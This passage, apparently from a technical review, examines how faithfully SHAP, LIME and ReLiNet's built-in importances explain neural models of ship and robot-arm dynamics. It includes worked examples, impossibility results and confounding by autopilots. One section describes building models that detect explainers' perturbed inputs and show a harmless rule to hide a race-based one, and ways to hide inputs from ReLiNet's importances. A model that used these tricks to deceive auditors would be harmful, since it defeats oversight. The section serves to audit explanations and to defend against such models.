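Beechey and Şimşek train a second network to predict the Shapley values, so the computation spent on training is shared across many explanations. They chose this for reinforcement learning because sampled values would have to be recomputed from scratch every time the controller changed. The second network can also make errors, so an assessor would have to check it too.

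### ReLiNet: a new linear equation at every step

A linear model needs no separate explanation, because each term in its equation is already the contribution of one input. Baier and colleagues keep this form but let the coefficients change from step to step, which makes ReLiNet a linear parameter-varying model. It performs these calculations at each step t:

h_t = RNN(u_t, h_(t−1))

A_t = W h_t, arranged as a matrix

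B_t = V h_t, arranged as a matrix

x_t = A_t x_(t−1) + B_t u_t

ŷ_t = C x_t

The recurrent network (RNN), here an LSTM, updates its hidden state h_t from the control inputs u_t. The learned matrices W and V turn h_t into the coefficients A_t and B_t. A_t carries the model's state x forward from the previous step, and B_t adds the effect of the control inputs. The learned matrix C, which is the same at every step, converts the state into the predicted outputs ŷ_t. A linear equation therefore predicts the joint angles, using coefficients that the network computes at each step.

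The initial state consists of the last measured outputs followed by zeros. The zeros fill extra entries that let the state carry unmeasured quantities. A separate recurrent network processes the 60 steps of history and supplies the first hidden state.

A two-step forecast shows where the importances come from. Suppose the state is a ship's heading and rate of turn, each step lasts one second, and C leaves the state unchanged. The network produces these equations:

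heading₁ = heading₀ + rate₀

rate₁ = 0.9 × rate₀ + 0.2 × rudder₁

heading₂ = heading₁ + rate₁

rate₂ = 0.8 × rate₁ + 0.1 × rudder₂

In matrix form, A₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.9), and A₂ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.8). B₁ is the column (0, 0.2), and B₂ is the column (0, 0.1). Substituting the first step into the second gives

x₂ = A₂A₁x₀ + A₂B₁u₁ + B₂u₂

The importance of the first rudder command is the product A₂B₁, the column (0.2, 0.16). Each degree of rudder in the first second adds 0.2 degrees to the final heading and 0.16 degrees per second to the final rate of turn. The 0.2 in B₁ affects only the rate of turn, and A₂ then converts part of that change into a change of heading. The importance of the second command is B₂. Its entry for heading is zero because the rudder has not yet had time to turn the ship.

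Suppose the ship starts at a heading of 10 degrees, turning at 0.5 degrees per second, and the rudder commands are 5 and then 10 degrees. The starting state contributes 10 + 1.9 × 0.5 = 10.95 degrees to the final heading. The first command contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 degree and the second contributes nothing, so the predicted heading is 11.95 degrees. Running the four equations in order gives the same answer.

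For a forecast of h steps, the importance of the command at step k is

C · A_h · A_(h−1) · … · A_(k+1) · B_k

For the first of 60 commands, this product contains 59 of the A matrices. If each of them shrank the state by a tenth, about 0.2 per cent of the command's original effect would remain. StableReLiNet guarantees that the effects of old commands fade. ReLiNet does not, but Baier and colleagues think it probably learned similar behaviour from the data.

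These products omit one way that commands affect the prediction. The network also uses the commands to determine A_t and B_t, so a different rudder order changes the coefficients as well as the number they multiply. The importances are coefficients for the commands as given, and may not predict the effect of changing a command.

### Reading a robot prediction

Baier and colleagues count one importance for every pairing of an input number with an output. With o outputs and c control inputs, and 60 steps each of history and forecast, that makes

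60 · o · (o + 2c)

The robot has six outputs and six control inputs, which gives 60 × 6 × 18 = 6,480. For the ship, the paper reports 5,040, but it lists seven outputs and four control inputs, which gives 60 × 7 × 15 = 6,300. The reported number would be right for six outputs, since 60 × 6 × 14 = 5,040.

For ReLiNet, about two-thirds of the robot's 6,480 importances are zero by design, which leaves 2,196 that can differ from zero, or 366 for each joint angle. The model's equations use only the last measured angles and the planned torques, so Baier and colleagues give all the other measurements in the 60-step history an importance of zero. Those measurements still affect the forecast through the first hidden state.

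By Baier and colleagues' measure, only 0.41 per cent of the importances reach 1 per cent of the normalised total, which is about 27 numbers, or four or five per joint. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly, even if they can inspect every weight. A list of four or five is much easier to understand, as long as the reader knows what the numbers mean.

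In Baier and colleagues' chart for the 21.25-degree prediction, each contribution is an importance multiplied by the actual torque. The first motor's contributions over the last six steps, or 0.6 seconds, are −0.01, 0.04, −0.17, 0.76, −3.14 and 11.6 degrees. The chart has a similar row for each of the other five motors.

The 36 listed contributions add up to about 5 degrees. The remaining 16.3 degrees are labeled "offset". According to ReLiNet's equations, this offset must be the contribution of the starting state plus whatever remains from the 54 earlier steps that the chart leaves out.

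The individual contributions are much larger than their total because many cancel out. In the final step, the first and fourth motors add 11.6 and 4.42 degrees, while the second and third subtract 4.83 and 3.86. The largest single contribution is more than twice the net contribution of all the listed torques, so on its own it gives a poor idea of how the model reached 21.25 degrees.

The first motor's contributions also change sign at every step, and each is about a quarter the size of the next. Either the torque was switching direction ten times a second, or the model gave successive torques opposite effects. The chart shows only the product of torque and importance, so it can't be used to tell which happened. A developer looking for faults would need to see torque and importance separately.

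ReLiNet also differs from SHAP in that it measures contributions from zero. Under the independence shortcut, the Shapley value of an input to a linear model is the input's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a motor holds up part of the arm with a steady torque of 100 newton-metres, and the coefficient is 0.05 degrees per newton-metre. ReLiNet gives the torque a contribution of 5 degrees, while SHAP gives it zero because the torque is at its average.

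### Uses on ships and in industry

Engineers have applied these methods to several machines, but not always to a model that predicts motion. *Deep Learning-Based Non-Parametric System Identification and Interpretability Analysis* (2025) applies SHAP to a network that does predict motion. The network is trained on Baier and Staab's simulated patrol-ship data and predicts four accelerations from the ship's velocities, rudder angles, propeller speed and wind. The SHAP values therefore explain the acceleration at one moment. They do not cover the two integrations needed to turn the accelerations into a path.

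When the network had only current measurements, the rudder angles were central to all four outputs. When it also had ten seconds of history, past velocities and rudder angles became prominent and the importance ranking changed substantially. The ship's dynamics were the same in both cases, so the change came from the models and their inputs.

The paper interprets the SHAP charts but reports no test of them. It also concludes from them that the chosen inputs improved accuracy. Shapley values cannot show this, because they divide a prediction among the inputs whether the prediction is right or wrong. The paper's separate comparison of prediction errors across different lengths of history is better evidence.

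*Explainable Neural Inverse Kinematics for Obstacle-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) also explains a predictor, though not one of dynamics. Its networks calculate the four joint angles that put a small robot arm's gripper in a desired position. Chen, Tsai and colleagues compared SHAP values with the arm's distance from obstacles in simulation, and report that networks with more evenly spread importances tended to keep the arm further from obstacles. This is weak evidence for a general link, because they compared only three networks, which also differed in other ways.

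On ships, the best-documented example explains a controller. Gjærum and colleagues started with a neural network that docks a simulated vessel by setting three thruster forces and two thruster angles. They trained a linear model tree to imitate it. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single inputs, such as whether the distance to the nearest obstacle is below some threshold. Each route through the questions ends at a leaf with its own linear equation. The importance of an input f is its share of that equation:

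I_f = a_f x_f / Σ_j |a_j x_j|

where a_f is the input's coefficient and x_f is its value. The tree had 681 leaves, so nobody could take in the whole of it, but it was fast enough to run beside the controller and explain each command as it was given.

Gjærum and colleagues checked how well the tree imitated the controller. Over 1,000 simulated dockings, the tree's average errors were between 7.6 and 9.3 per cent of each command's range. When the tree steered the vessel in place of the controller, it failed about 3 per cent more often. The two differed most clearly when the original controller failed, which is when an investigator would most want an explanation.

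The tree's importances were checked only informally. Near the berth, the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle had the highest importances, and both were among the inputs changing most. The formula ignores the questions that lead to a leaf, a gap the paper acknowledges. Distance to the quay could therefore determine which equation applies and still get a small importance. ReLiNet has a similar gap, because its importances ignore how the network computed the coefficients.

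An earlier paper, *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021), applied Kernel SHAP, LIME and linear model trees to a docking controller and discussed how well each suited the task. Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025), in *ExAMPC*, use SHAP to explain model-predictive control of a self-parking car and a racing car. They train a model to imitate the controller's planned path and commands, then explain that model. As with the docking tree, the explanation applies to the real controller only as far as the imitation is accurate.

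The most thorough check was done on a controller for a factory's compressed-air system. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained the controller in simulation to set the output of up to three compressors. They calculated Shapley values for 120 states, using the average over another 1,024 states as the baseline, and compared the results with those of two other methods. One calculates how sharply the controller's output changes with a very small change in each input. The other holds the pressure fixed at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, varies the forecast demand and records the controller's commands.

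The methods mostly gave air pressure the highest importance, followed by the nearest demand forecast. But in one set-up, SHAP ranked a compressor's current output above that forecast, while the small-change method ranked the forecast higher. The methods measure different things, so this disagreement alone does not show that either was wrong. The direct tests with varied demand are stronger evidence because they show what the controller does without dividing its output into shares.

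Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on a controller after only five rounds of training. It ranked a compressor's current output above pressure, which they call incorrect. But the ranking may have been accurate for a controller that had not yet learned anything sensible. They conclude that explanations are informative only if the controller already performs reasonably and plausibly. Developers who dismiss implausible explanations for that reason cannot also count plausible ones as evidence that the controller is sound.

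## Does a faithful explanation say what happens if an input changes?

A chart of input importances can look plausible and still misrepresent the model. Researchers therefore test explanations for faithfulness, which means agreement with the model's behaviour. They use two tests, and an explanation can pass one perfectly while failing the other.

An explanation passes the adding-up test if its contributions, each an importance multiplied by its input, sum to the model's output. It passes the change test if its importances correctly predict how the output changes when an input changes. The adding-up test is enough for a developer checking the model's arithmetic, but anyone who wants to know what five more degrees of rudder would do needs an explanation that passes the change test.

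### Two formulas called infidelity

Baier and colleagues score their explanations by infidelity, where 0 is perfect. For each test sequence, they multiply every importance by its input, add up the products, and compare the total with the model's prediction for the last step of the horizon:

INF = (1/o) · Σⱼ √( (1/(n·σⱼ²)) · Σᵢ (ŷᵢⱼ − y*ᵢⱼ)² ), with y* = F · x

Here x contains all the inputs of a sequence, F contains their importances, and y* is the total. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the NRMSE, so this is the NRMSE between the model and its explanation.

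They describe their measure as similar to one by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, which uses this formula:

INFD = E[ ( I·F − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a random change to the inputs, and E is the average over many such changes. The term I·F is the change in output predicted from the importances, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change when the model runs on both inputs. This is a change test, whereas the formula of Baier and colleagues is an adding-up test because it never changes an input.

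The two formulas test the same thing when the only change allowed is to set every input to zero. Then I equals x, and the second formula compares F·x with f(x) − f(0). ReLiNet's equations have no constant terms, so f(0) is zero and the comparison becomes the adding-up test. For a ship, this means considering what would happen with no propeller, rudder, wind or motion. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each for a different choice of changes. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes the tester tried.

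ReLiNet scores 0.0 on all three test sets. No other score was possible, because its importances are the coefficients of the equation that produced the prediction. The score confirms that the software multiplies and adds correctly, but it is not experimental evidence about the change test.

### A model that passes one test and fails the other

A model with a single input is enough to show the difference:

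y = b(u) · u, with b(u) = 1 − 0.4u

Like ReLiNet, it multiplies the input by a coefficient that depends on the input. At u = 2 the coefficient is 0.2, so the stated importance is +0.2 and the prediction is 0.4. The input's contribution, 0.2 × 2, equals the prediction.

Raising u from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction by 1.0, from 0.4 to −0.6, although the coefficient of 0.2 at u = 2 would lead a reader to expect a rise of 0.2. The coefficient itself changes with u and is −0.2 at u = 3. Even for tiny changes around u = 2, the coefficient has the wrong sign, because the model multiplies out to y = u − 0.4u², and its slope there is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.

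The infidelity formula of Yeh and colleagues detects the problem. For input changes of ±0.1, the stated importance of +0.2 has an infidelity of about 0.0064, while the slope of −0.6 has an infidelity of 0.000016, 400 times lower.

The same thing can happen in any model whose prediction is F(x) · x. If the inputs change from x to x + Δ, simple algebra gives

f(x + Δ) − f(x) = F(x)·Δ + [ F(x + Δ) − F(x) ]·(x + Δ)

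F(x)·Δ is the change predicted from the importances. The rest comes from the change in the importances, multiplied by all the new inputs. In the example, the predicted change is +0.2 and the rest is −0.4 × 3 = −1.2, for a total of −1.0.

In ReLiNet, the importances change because the matrices A_t and B_t depend on the commands through the hidden state. A different command at step k changes A_k and B_k, and it can also change every later pair because each hidden state feeds into the next. Changing the first of 60 commands can therefore alter all 60 pairs.

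The two-step ship forecast from the previous section shows how this works. The rate of turn in the final second was

rate₂ = 0.8 × rate₁ + 0.1 × rudder₂

and the first rudder command had an importance of 0.16 for it. With rudder commands of 5 and then 10 degrees, rate₁ is 1.45 and rate₂ is 2.16 degrees per second. Now suppose the network has learned that a ship loses speed in a turn, which makes its rudder less effective. Each extra degree of rudder in the first second lowers the coefficient of 0.1 by 0.02, and all the other coefficients stay the same.

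If the first command is 6 degrees instead of 5, rate₁ rises to 1.65. The rate of turn in the final second is then 0.8 × 1.65 + 0.08 × 10 = 2.12. Based on the importance, we would expect the rate to rise by 0.16, but it falls by 0.04.

ReLiNet's coefficients respond to its inputs, which makes it more flexible than a linear regression. If they didn't, its forecasts would be a linear function of the inputs, and it could not represent a rudder that loses its effect at large angles. However, ReLiNet's importances leave out how the coefficients change when an input changes.

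Two networks can also make the same predictions but give the inputs different importances. In the earlier toy model, the rate of turn is 0.01 × speed × rudder angle. At a speed of 8 metres per second and a rudder angle of 10 degrees, one network could compute a coefficient of 0.08 for the rudder from the speed, and give speed a coefficient of zero. Another could compute a coefficient of 0.1 for speed from the rudder angle, and give the rudder zero. Both predict 0.8 degrees per second here and agree at every other speed and angle, and both have an infidelity of 0.0 by the measure of Baier and colleagues. Yet the whole turn is due to the rudder in the first explanation and to the speed in the second.

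Training doesn't prevent this, because it penalises only prediction errors. Baier and colleagues trained each model ten times, so comparing those runs would show how much the importances depend on chance.

### Inputs with an importance of zero

ReLiNet's inputs include an initial window of measurements and commands from the 60 steps before the forecast begins. Baier and colleagues' explanations give the last measured outputs in this window the importance C · A_(w+h) · … · A_(w+1), and give every earlier output and every past command zero. In a forecast of one robot joint, 354 past angles and 360 past torques get zero importance, which is 714 of the 1,080 inputs. But a separate recurrent network uses the whole window to set the first hidden state, which influences every A and B in the forecast.

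Suppose a ship's roll sensor sticks for ten seconds and recovers half a minute before the forecast begins. The false readings change the first hidden state and may distort every coefficient after it, but each false reading has an importance of zero. A developer who used the importances to look for the cause of a bad forecast would find only the planned commands and the last measurement. For the same reason, the importances would not reveal data leakage through the window.

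The window probably affects the forecast, because Baier and colleagues added the extra network to make multistep forecasts more accurate. A developer can measure its influence by substituting a different but realistic history, keeping the last measurement and the planned commands the same, and running the model again. The zeros do little harm if the forecast hardly changes, but if it changes a lot, the explanation should mark those importances as missing instead of zero.

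LIME does not have this particular gap because it can alter a reading in the window like any other input. The resulting change in the prediction includes any effect that passes through the hidden state.

### How ReLiNet scored against LIME

Baier and colleagues compared the explanations on infidelity, the Lipschitz estimate (a measure of robustness) and simplicity. Lower scores are better for the first two, and higher scores are better for simplicity.

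| Measure | Data | LIME, for the LSTM | ReLiNet | StableReLiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Ship, routine | 2,959.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Ship, out-of-distribution | 1,371.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Robot arm | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz estimate | Ship, routine | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| | Ship, out-of-distribution | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | Robot arm | 1.72 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
| Simplicity | Ship, routine | 99.82% | 99.83% | 99.60% |
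| | Ship, out-of-distribution | 99.82% | 99.83% | 99.60% |
| | Robot arm | 99.63% | 99.59% | 99.55% |

LIME's infidelity scores are very poor. An explanation that always gave the average prediction, whatever the inputs, would score about 1. LIME's score of 2,959.4 for the LSTM means that its totals missed the model's predictions by about 3,000 standard deviations, averaged over the outputs. If the roll angle had a standard deviation of 5 degrees, that would be an error of nearly 15,000 degrees. Baier and colleagues conclude that multistep models are hard to explain faithfully with LIME.

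Another possible reason is that LIME's linear fit normally includes a constant, and the infidelity formula has no place for one. In the toy ship model, LIME assigned contributions of 0.8 each to speed and rudder angle, and its constant was −0.8. The three add up to 0.8, which is the correct prediction, but without the constant the total is 1.6, even though LIME's slopes are exactly right.

The constant can matter even more if LIME fits its coefficients with Lasso. When Lasso removes small coefficients, the constant has to make up for their missing contributions. Baier and colleagues used Lasso, and so does the version of LIME in the toolkit PiML, described in PiML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*.

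The research code is public in the deepsysid toolkit. Its instructions list a command for explaining a model but do not cover what happens to LIME's constant. The three infidelity scores are weak evidence against LIME until someone reruns the comparison with the constant included.

Even with the constant restored, a difference in scores could come from the models as well as from the explanation methods, because LIME explained the LSTM, while ReLiNet and StableReLiNet provided their own explanations. A fairer experiment would apply LIME to ReLiNet and run the change test on both LIME's explanation and ReLiNet's own.

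The result of that experiment could go either way. For the model y = b(u) · u at u = 2, LIME with closely spaced copies would find a slope of about −0.6, which is nearly right for small changes, and a constant of about 1.6. Without the constant, its total would be −1.2 instead of 0.4, so the formula of Baier and colleagues would rank it far below the stated importance of +0.2, even though +0.2 has the wrong sign.

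**Robustness.** An explanation is robust if similar inputs get similar explanations. Baier and colleagues add random disturbances ε to the inputs and record the largest ratio

LIP = max ‖Φ(x + ε) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖ε‖

where Φ(x) is the list of importances for the input x, and the double bars measure the overall size of a list of numbers. ReLiNet's score is far lower than LIME's on the ship, and about a quarter of LIME's on the robot. Part of LIME's score may come from its random sampling, which can change an explanation even when the input stays the same.

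An explanation can be robust without being correct, since one that never changed would get a perfect score of 0. In the one-input example, the stated importance changes by 0.4 for each unit of u and the true slope by 0.8, so the misleading number looks twice as robust as the correct one. However, Yeh and colleagues found that the right amount of smoothing can make an explanation both more robust and more faithful.

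ReLiNet's robustness score is still useful, because it bears on the change test. Importances foretell a change badly when they themselves shift with the inputs. By the formula for f(x + Δ) − f(x), the error in the foretold change is at most

LIP × (size of the change) × (size of the new input)

In the example, this is 0.4 × 1 × 3 = 1.2, which equals the error for the step from 2 to 3. ReLiNet's low Lipschitz estimates on the ship are therefore better evidence than its infidelity of 0.0 that its importances can be used to predict the effect of changing an input. But they do not show how large the errors are, because errors can also grow with the overall size of the input, which may be large for a ship forecast with hundreds of input numbers. The estimates also cover only the disturbances that Baier and colleagues tried, and another disturbance could give a higher ratio.

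**Simplicity** is the share of importances below 1 per cent of the normalised total. Baier and colleagues point out that simpler explanations tend to be less faithful, because fewer inputs can rarely reproduce a prediction fully. All the explanations score above 99.5 per cent, but inputs that get zero importance by design raise ReLiNet's scores. Without those inputs, about 27 of the robot model's remaining 2,196 importances reach the 1 per cent threshold, and its simplicity falls from 99.59 to 98.8 per cent.

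The measure also depends on units. A torque's importance is in degrees per newton-metre, and an angle's is in degrees per degree. Unless the developer first puts all inputs on a common scale, switching the torques to kilonewton-metres would multiply their importances by 1,000 without changing the model.

StableReLiNet has the lowest simplicity on all three test sets, although Baier and colleagues expected it to give the simplest explanations because the effects of its older commands must fade. On the ship data, 0.40 per cent of its importances count as large, compared with 0.17 per cent for ReLiNet.

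### What the impossibility theorems rule out

One might hope to avoid these problems with a method that rests on stronger mathematical principles, such as SHAP. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at the change test, under four conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline data.
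- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour close to the present input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

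SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated gradients averages the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the current input.

The theorem concerns a person who sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of the model. For example, the prediction may either rise or fall as the rudder angle increases. Sensitivity is the person's chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

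specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rising" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. No way of interpreting the attributions can beat these guesses for every model in the class.

The proof works by changing the model far from the current input. Suppose the rudder is at 10 degrees, and the baseline data contain angles of 0 and 30 degrees equally often. A model predicts a rate of turn of zero at 0 degrees and 0.5 degrees per second at 10 degrees, rising by 0.05 for each further degree. With a single input, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction.

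| Prediction at 30 degrees | Average prediction | Shapley value at 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

The three models are identical near 10 degrees, where more rudder means a faster turn. Yet the Shapley value can be positive, zero or negative. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, the class contains a model with both. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the input raises the prediction, and a zero attribution does not imply that the input has no effect.

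These are worst-case results, and attributions may be much more reliable for a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case, using models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline that meets a mild condition, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

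They also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and picked 20 examples. To find the true effect of an input, they made 20 copies of each example, varied that input across a range around its original value, and ran the network on every copy. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower an input and for deciding whether the input mattered. Simple slopes and LIME could do better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. None of the datasets recorded machines in motion, so the methods may do better or worse on a ship model.

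The theorem does not directly cover ReLiNet, because ReLiNet's contributions add up to the prediction but need not satisfy the linearity condition. They still do not reliably show what happens if an input changes, since the two networks that divided a turn between speed and rudder in opposite ways had identical predictions everywhere.

### Models built to look harmless

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide what it does. The method works because LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of a record, and these copies often look unlike any real record.

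The model has three parts: a harmful rule, a harmless rule, and a detector trained to tell real records from altered copies. In one test, the harmful rule used only race to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The model applied this rule to real records and switched to the harmless rule, which used an irrelevant input, whenever the detector classified a record as an altered copy. LIME and SHAP based their explanations mostly on altered copies, so the explanations could point to the irrelevant input even though race decided the real cases.

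The trick would be easy to repeat with a ship dynamics model. Altered copies of an input often contain rudder movements that no steering gear could make, so a rule that looks for sudden jumps could detect them. An assessor can make detection harder by using only changes that could occur at sea, such as delaying a rudder order by five seconds or substituting a stretch of history from another voyage.

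This trick does not work on ReLiNet's importances, because ReLiNet computes them without altered copies. But a dishonest developer has other options that an infidelity of 0.0 would not reveal. The network could shift importance from one input to another without changing any prediction, as in the example of speed and rudder angle. It could also use an unwelcome input only through the initial window, where the importance is zero.

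### Better ways to find the effect of a change

The model's slope correctly shows what happens when an input changes slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the slope always distinguishes an input that matters from one that doesn't, if the changes are small enough. Standard software can calculate the slopes of a recurrent network exactly, including every effect that passes through the hidden state. ReLiNet could therefore report slopes next to its importances, which would cover the 714 inputs that now get an importance of zero.

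A slope becomes less reliable as the change in the input grows. In the one-input example, extrapolating from the slope at u = 2 gives a rise of 0.6 in the prediction when u is lowered to 1, but the actual rise is 0.2.

For larger changes, the most dependable method is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the user has defined the question precisely, and they found that it can outperform more elaborate methods. A model-predictive controller already does this when it compares two candidate rudder sequences.

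The amount of computation depends on how many input changes the developer tests. Trying 20 values for each of the robot's 360 planned torques would take 7,200 forecasts per test sequence. Scaling each motor's torque up or down over the whole horizon would take only 120 forecasts. Scaling would also be more realistic, because a motor's torque rarely changes for a tenth of a second and then returns exactly to its previous course.

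A developer could use the same runs to carry out the missing test of ReLiNet. For each realistic input change, they would compare the difference between the two forecasts with the difference predicted from the importances, and report the typical error and how often the predicted sign was wrong. The ship data, robot data and code are public.

Rerunning the model with a changed input predicts the motion for a list of commands fixed in advance. On a working ship, a controller would react to the changed motion by giving different commands. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, argue that standard explanation methods often overlook this feedback because they were designed for single predictions. *AutoLIME and PWA LIME towards robust explanations of deep dynamical models* notes that few researchers have applied such methods to dynamic systems.

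Porcari and colleagues explain the controller instead of the model. They approximate its behaviour around one recorded path with linear equations, and then calculate which objective would make that behaviour optimal. The objective has the form

Σ ( xᵀQx + uᵀRu )

where x is the deviation of the state from its target, u is the command, and the matrices Q and R set the penalties for deviations and for control effort. A large Q relative to R means that the controller accepts a lot of effort to stay on target. To test the method, they applied it to simulated model-predictive controllers whose penalties they had set themselves, so they could compare the explanation with a known answer. Tests of importances for dynamics models seldom have such an answer to compare with.

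Another approach is to restrict the model so that its importances must pass the change test. A linear model with fixed coefficients meets this requirement, but a less drastic restriction would be to let ReLiNet's recurrent network use the history but not the planned commands. The coefficients would then be fixed before the forecast began, so the importance of each planned command would predict the effect of changing it by any amount. Baier and colleagues note that earlier linear parameter-varying models often take their coefficients from an external signal. Those models have the same property as long as the commands do not affect the signal.

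A model of this kind loses accuracy in hard manoeuvres, because within one forecast it would predict exactly three times as much effect from 30 degrees of rudder as from 10. That may be acceptable for a ship that makes small course corrections in open water, but probably not for one that has to turn sharply in a harbour.

Developers can also calculate a guarantee that covers a range of changes. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 − 0.8u. For every u between 1.5 and 2.5, the slope is between −1.0 and −0.2, so raising u within that range always lowers the prediction. Between 1 and 2, the slope runs from +0.2 to −0.6, so developers cannot guarantee whether raising u will raise or lower the prediction.

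Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) also use sampling to certify explanations in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They estimate how often a classifier's answer stays the same when it gets inputs beyond those the explanation marks as important. Their method works with any classifier and gives a statistical guarantee on the estimate. A dynamics model outputs numbers instead of classes, so a developer would first have to decide how large a change in the forecast counts as a different answer.

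Guaranteed ranges for a recurrent network tend to widen over a long forecast, because the uncertainty from each step carries into the next. After 60 steps, the range for the effect of the first rudder command may include both positive and negative values. The developer can shorten the forecast or allow only smaller input changes until the sign of the effect is certain, but the guarantee will cover only that shorter forecast or those smaller changes.

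## Do the importances describe the machine or only the model?

When a developer changes an input and reruns a model, the result shows how the model responds. The real machine may respond differently, even if the model has predicted every recorded movement correctly. This can happen when two inputs always changed together in the records, so the data don't show which of them had the effect. Autopilots and other controllers often cause this problem because they set the commands according to the machine's motion.

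### A rudder that seems to do nothing

Suppose a ship's yaw rate, the speed at which its heading changes, follows the equation

r′ = 0.9r + 0.2d

where r is the yaw rate now, r′ is the yaw rate one step later and d is the rudder angle. With the rudder in the middle, the water slows a turn by a tenth at each step. Each degree of rudder adds 0.2 to the yaw rate.

While the sensors are recording, an autopilot keeps the ship on a straight course. Whenever a gust starts the ship turning, the autopilot applies opposite rudder according to the rule d = −0.5r. Putting this rule into the equation gives

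r′ = 0.9r − 0.1r = 0.8r

The equation r′ = 0.8r has no rudder in it, but it fits the records exactly as well as the true one. So does every other equation of the form

r′ = (0.8 + 0.5b)r + bd

On the real ship, b is 0.2. If training happens to settle on b = 0, the model's rudder does nothing, and with b = −0.2 it turns the ship the wrong way. Recording for longer doesn't help as long as the autopilot follows the same rule.

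The equations stop agreeing when an engineer doubles the autopilot's gain, so that d = −r.

| Equation | Effect of one degree of rudder | Forecast with the old autopilot | Forecast with the doubled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r′ = 0.9r + 0.2d (true) | +0.2 | 0.8r | 0.7r |
| r′ = 0.8r | 0 | 0.8r | 0.8r |
| r′ = 0.7r − 0.2d | −0.2 | 0.8r | 0.9r |

After ten steps with the new gain, about 3 per cent of the original turn remains on the real ship. The equation without a rudder predicts 11 per cent, and the one with the reversed rudder predicts 35 per cent. A model-predictive controller using r′ = 0.8r would do even worse, because it would forecast the same motion for every rudder angle, and those forecasts would provide no reason to move the rudder.

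An explanation that gives the rudder zero importance describes the model r′ = 0.8r perfectly and passes both the adding-up test and the change test, but it is wrong about the ship, which does respond to its rudder.

Whether a dataset has this problem depends on how its commands were generated. The simulated ship data of Baier, Boukhers and Staab avoid it because the commands, though they imitate a human operator's, do not react to the ship's motion. The KUKA robot data have it because a feedback controller calculated the torques from the arm's motion. The ambiguity is smaller than in the autopilot example because the arm followed many different paths, so its torques were not a fixed multiple of its state.

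### Two Shapley values for the same rudder

The example is simple enough to test whether a better explanation method, such as Shapley values, would reveal what the rudder really does. If yaw rate and rudder angle both average zero, then when the yaw rate is one unit above its average, the autopilot sets the rudder to −0.5 and the true equation predicts 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

To divide this 0.8 between the two inputs, SHAP computes the expected prediction when only one of them is known. It can vary the unknown input independently, as if the autopilot did not exist, or keep the correlation and infer the unknown input from the known one.

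| Known inputs | Expected prediction, inputs varied independently | Expected prediction, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Yaw rate | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Rudder | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, adding the rudder changes the prediction by −0.1 whether it is added first or last, so its Shapley value is −0.1. If the calculation keeps the correlation between the inputs, adding the rudder first raises the prediction by 0.8 and adding it last changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.4.

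The two numbers have opposite signs because they measure different things. The −0.1 is the effect of this rudder angle in the equation, compared with an average angle, and it is negative because the rudder slows the turn. The +0.4 is how much knowing the rudder angle raises the expected forecast. Someone who sees the autopilot holding opposite rudder can infer that the ship is turning, and should expect a higher yaw rate than usual.

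Researchers disagree about which version to use. The main argument for varying inputs independently is that an input the model ignores should get zero. With the correlation kept, the rudder gets 0.4 even in the equation r′ = 0.8r, which does not contain it. That could badly mislead an assessor checking whether a model uses a certain sensor. But varying inputs independently means running the model on combinations that never occurred, such as a fast turn with the rudder in the middle. The model wasn't trained on those combinations, so its output may mean little.

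SHAP's definition accounts for correlation between a model's inputs, but the common shortcut for computing SHAP values treats the inputs as independent. Two programs can therefore both report "SHAP values" for the same rudder, but with opposite signs.

The three equations that fit the autopilot's records show what each version can and cannot detect.

| Equation | Yaw rate and rudder, varied independently | Yaw rate and rudder, correlation kept |
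|---|---|---|
| r′ = 0.9r + 0.2d (true) | 0.9 and −0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| r′ = 0.8r | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
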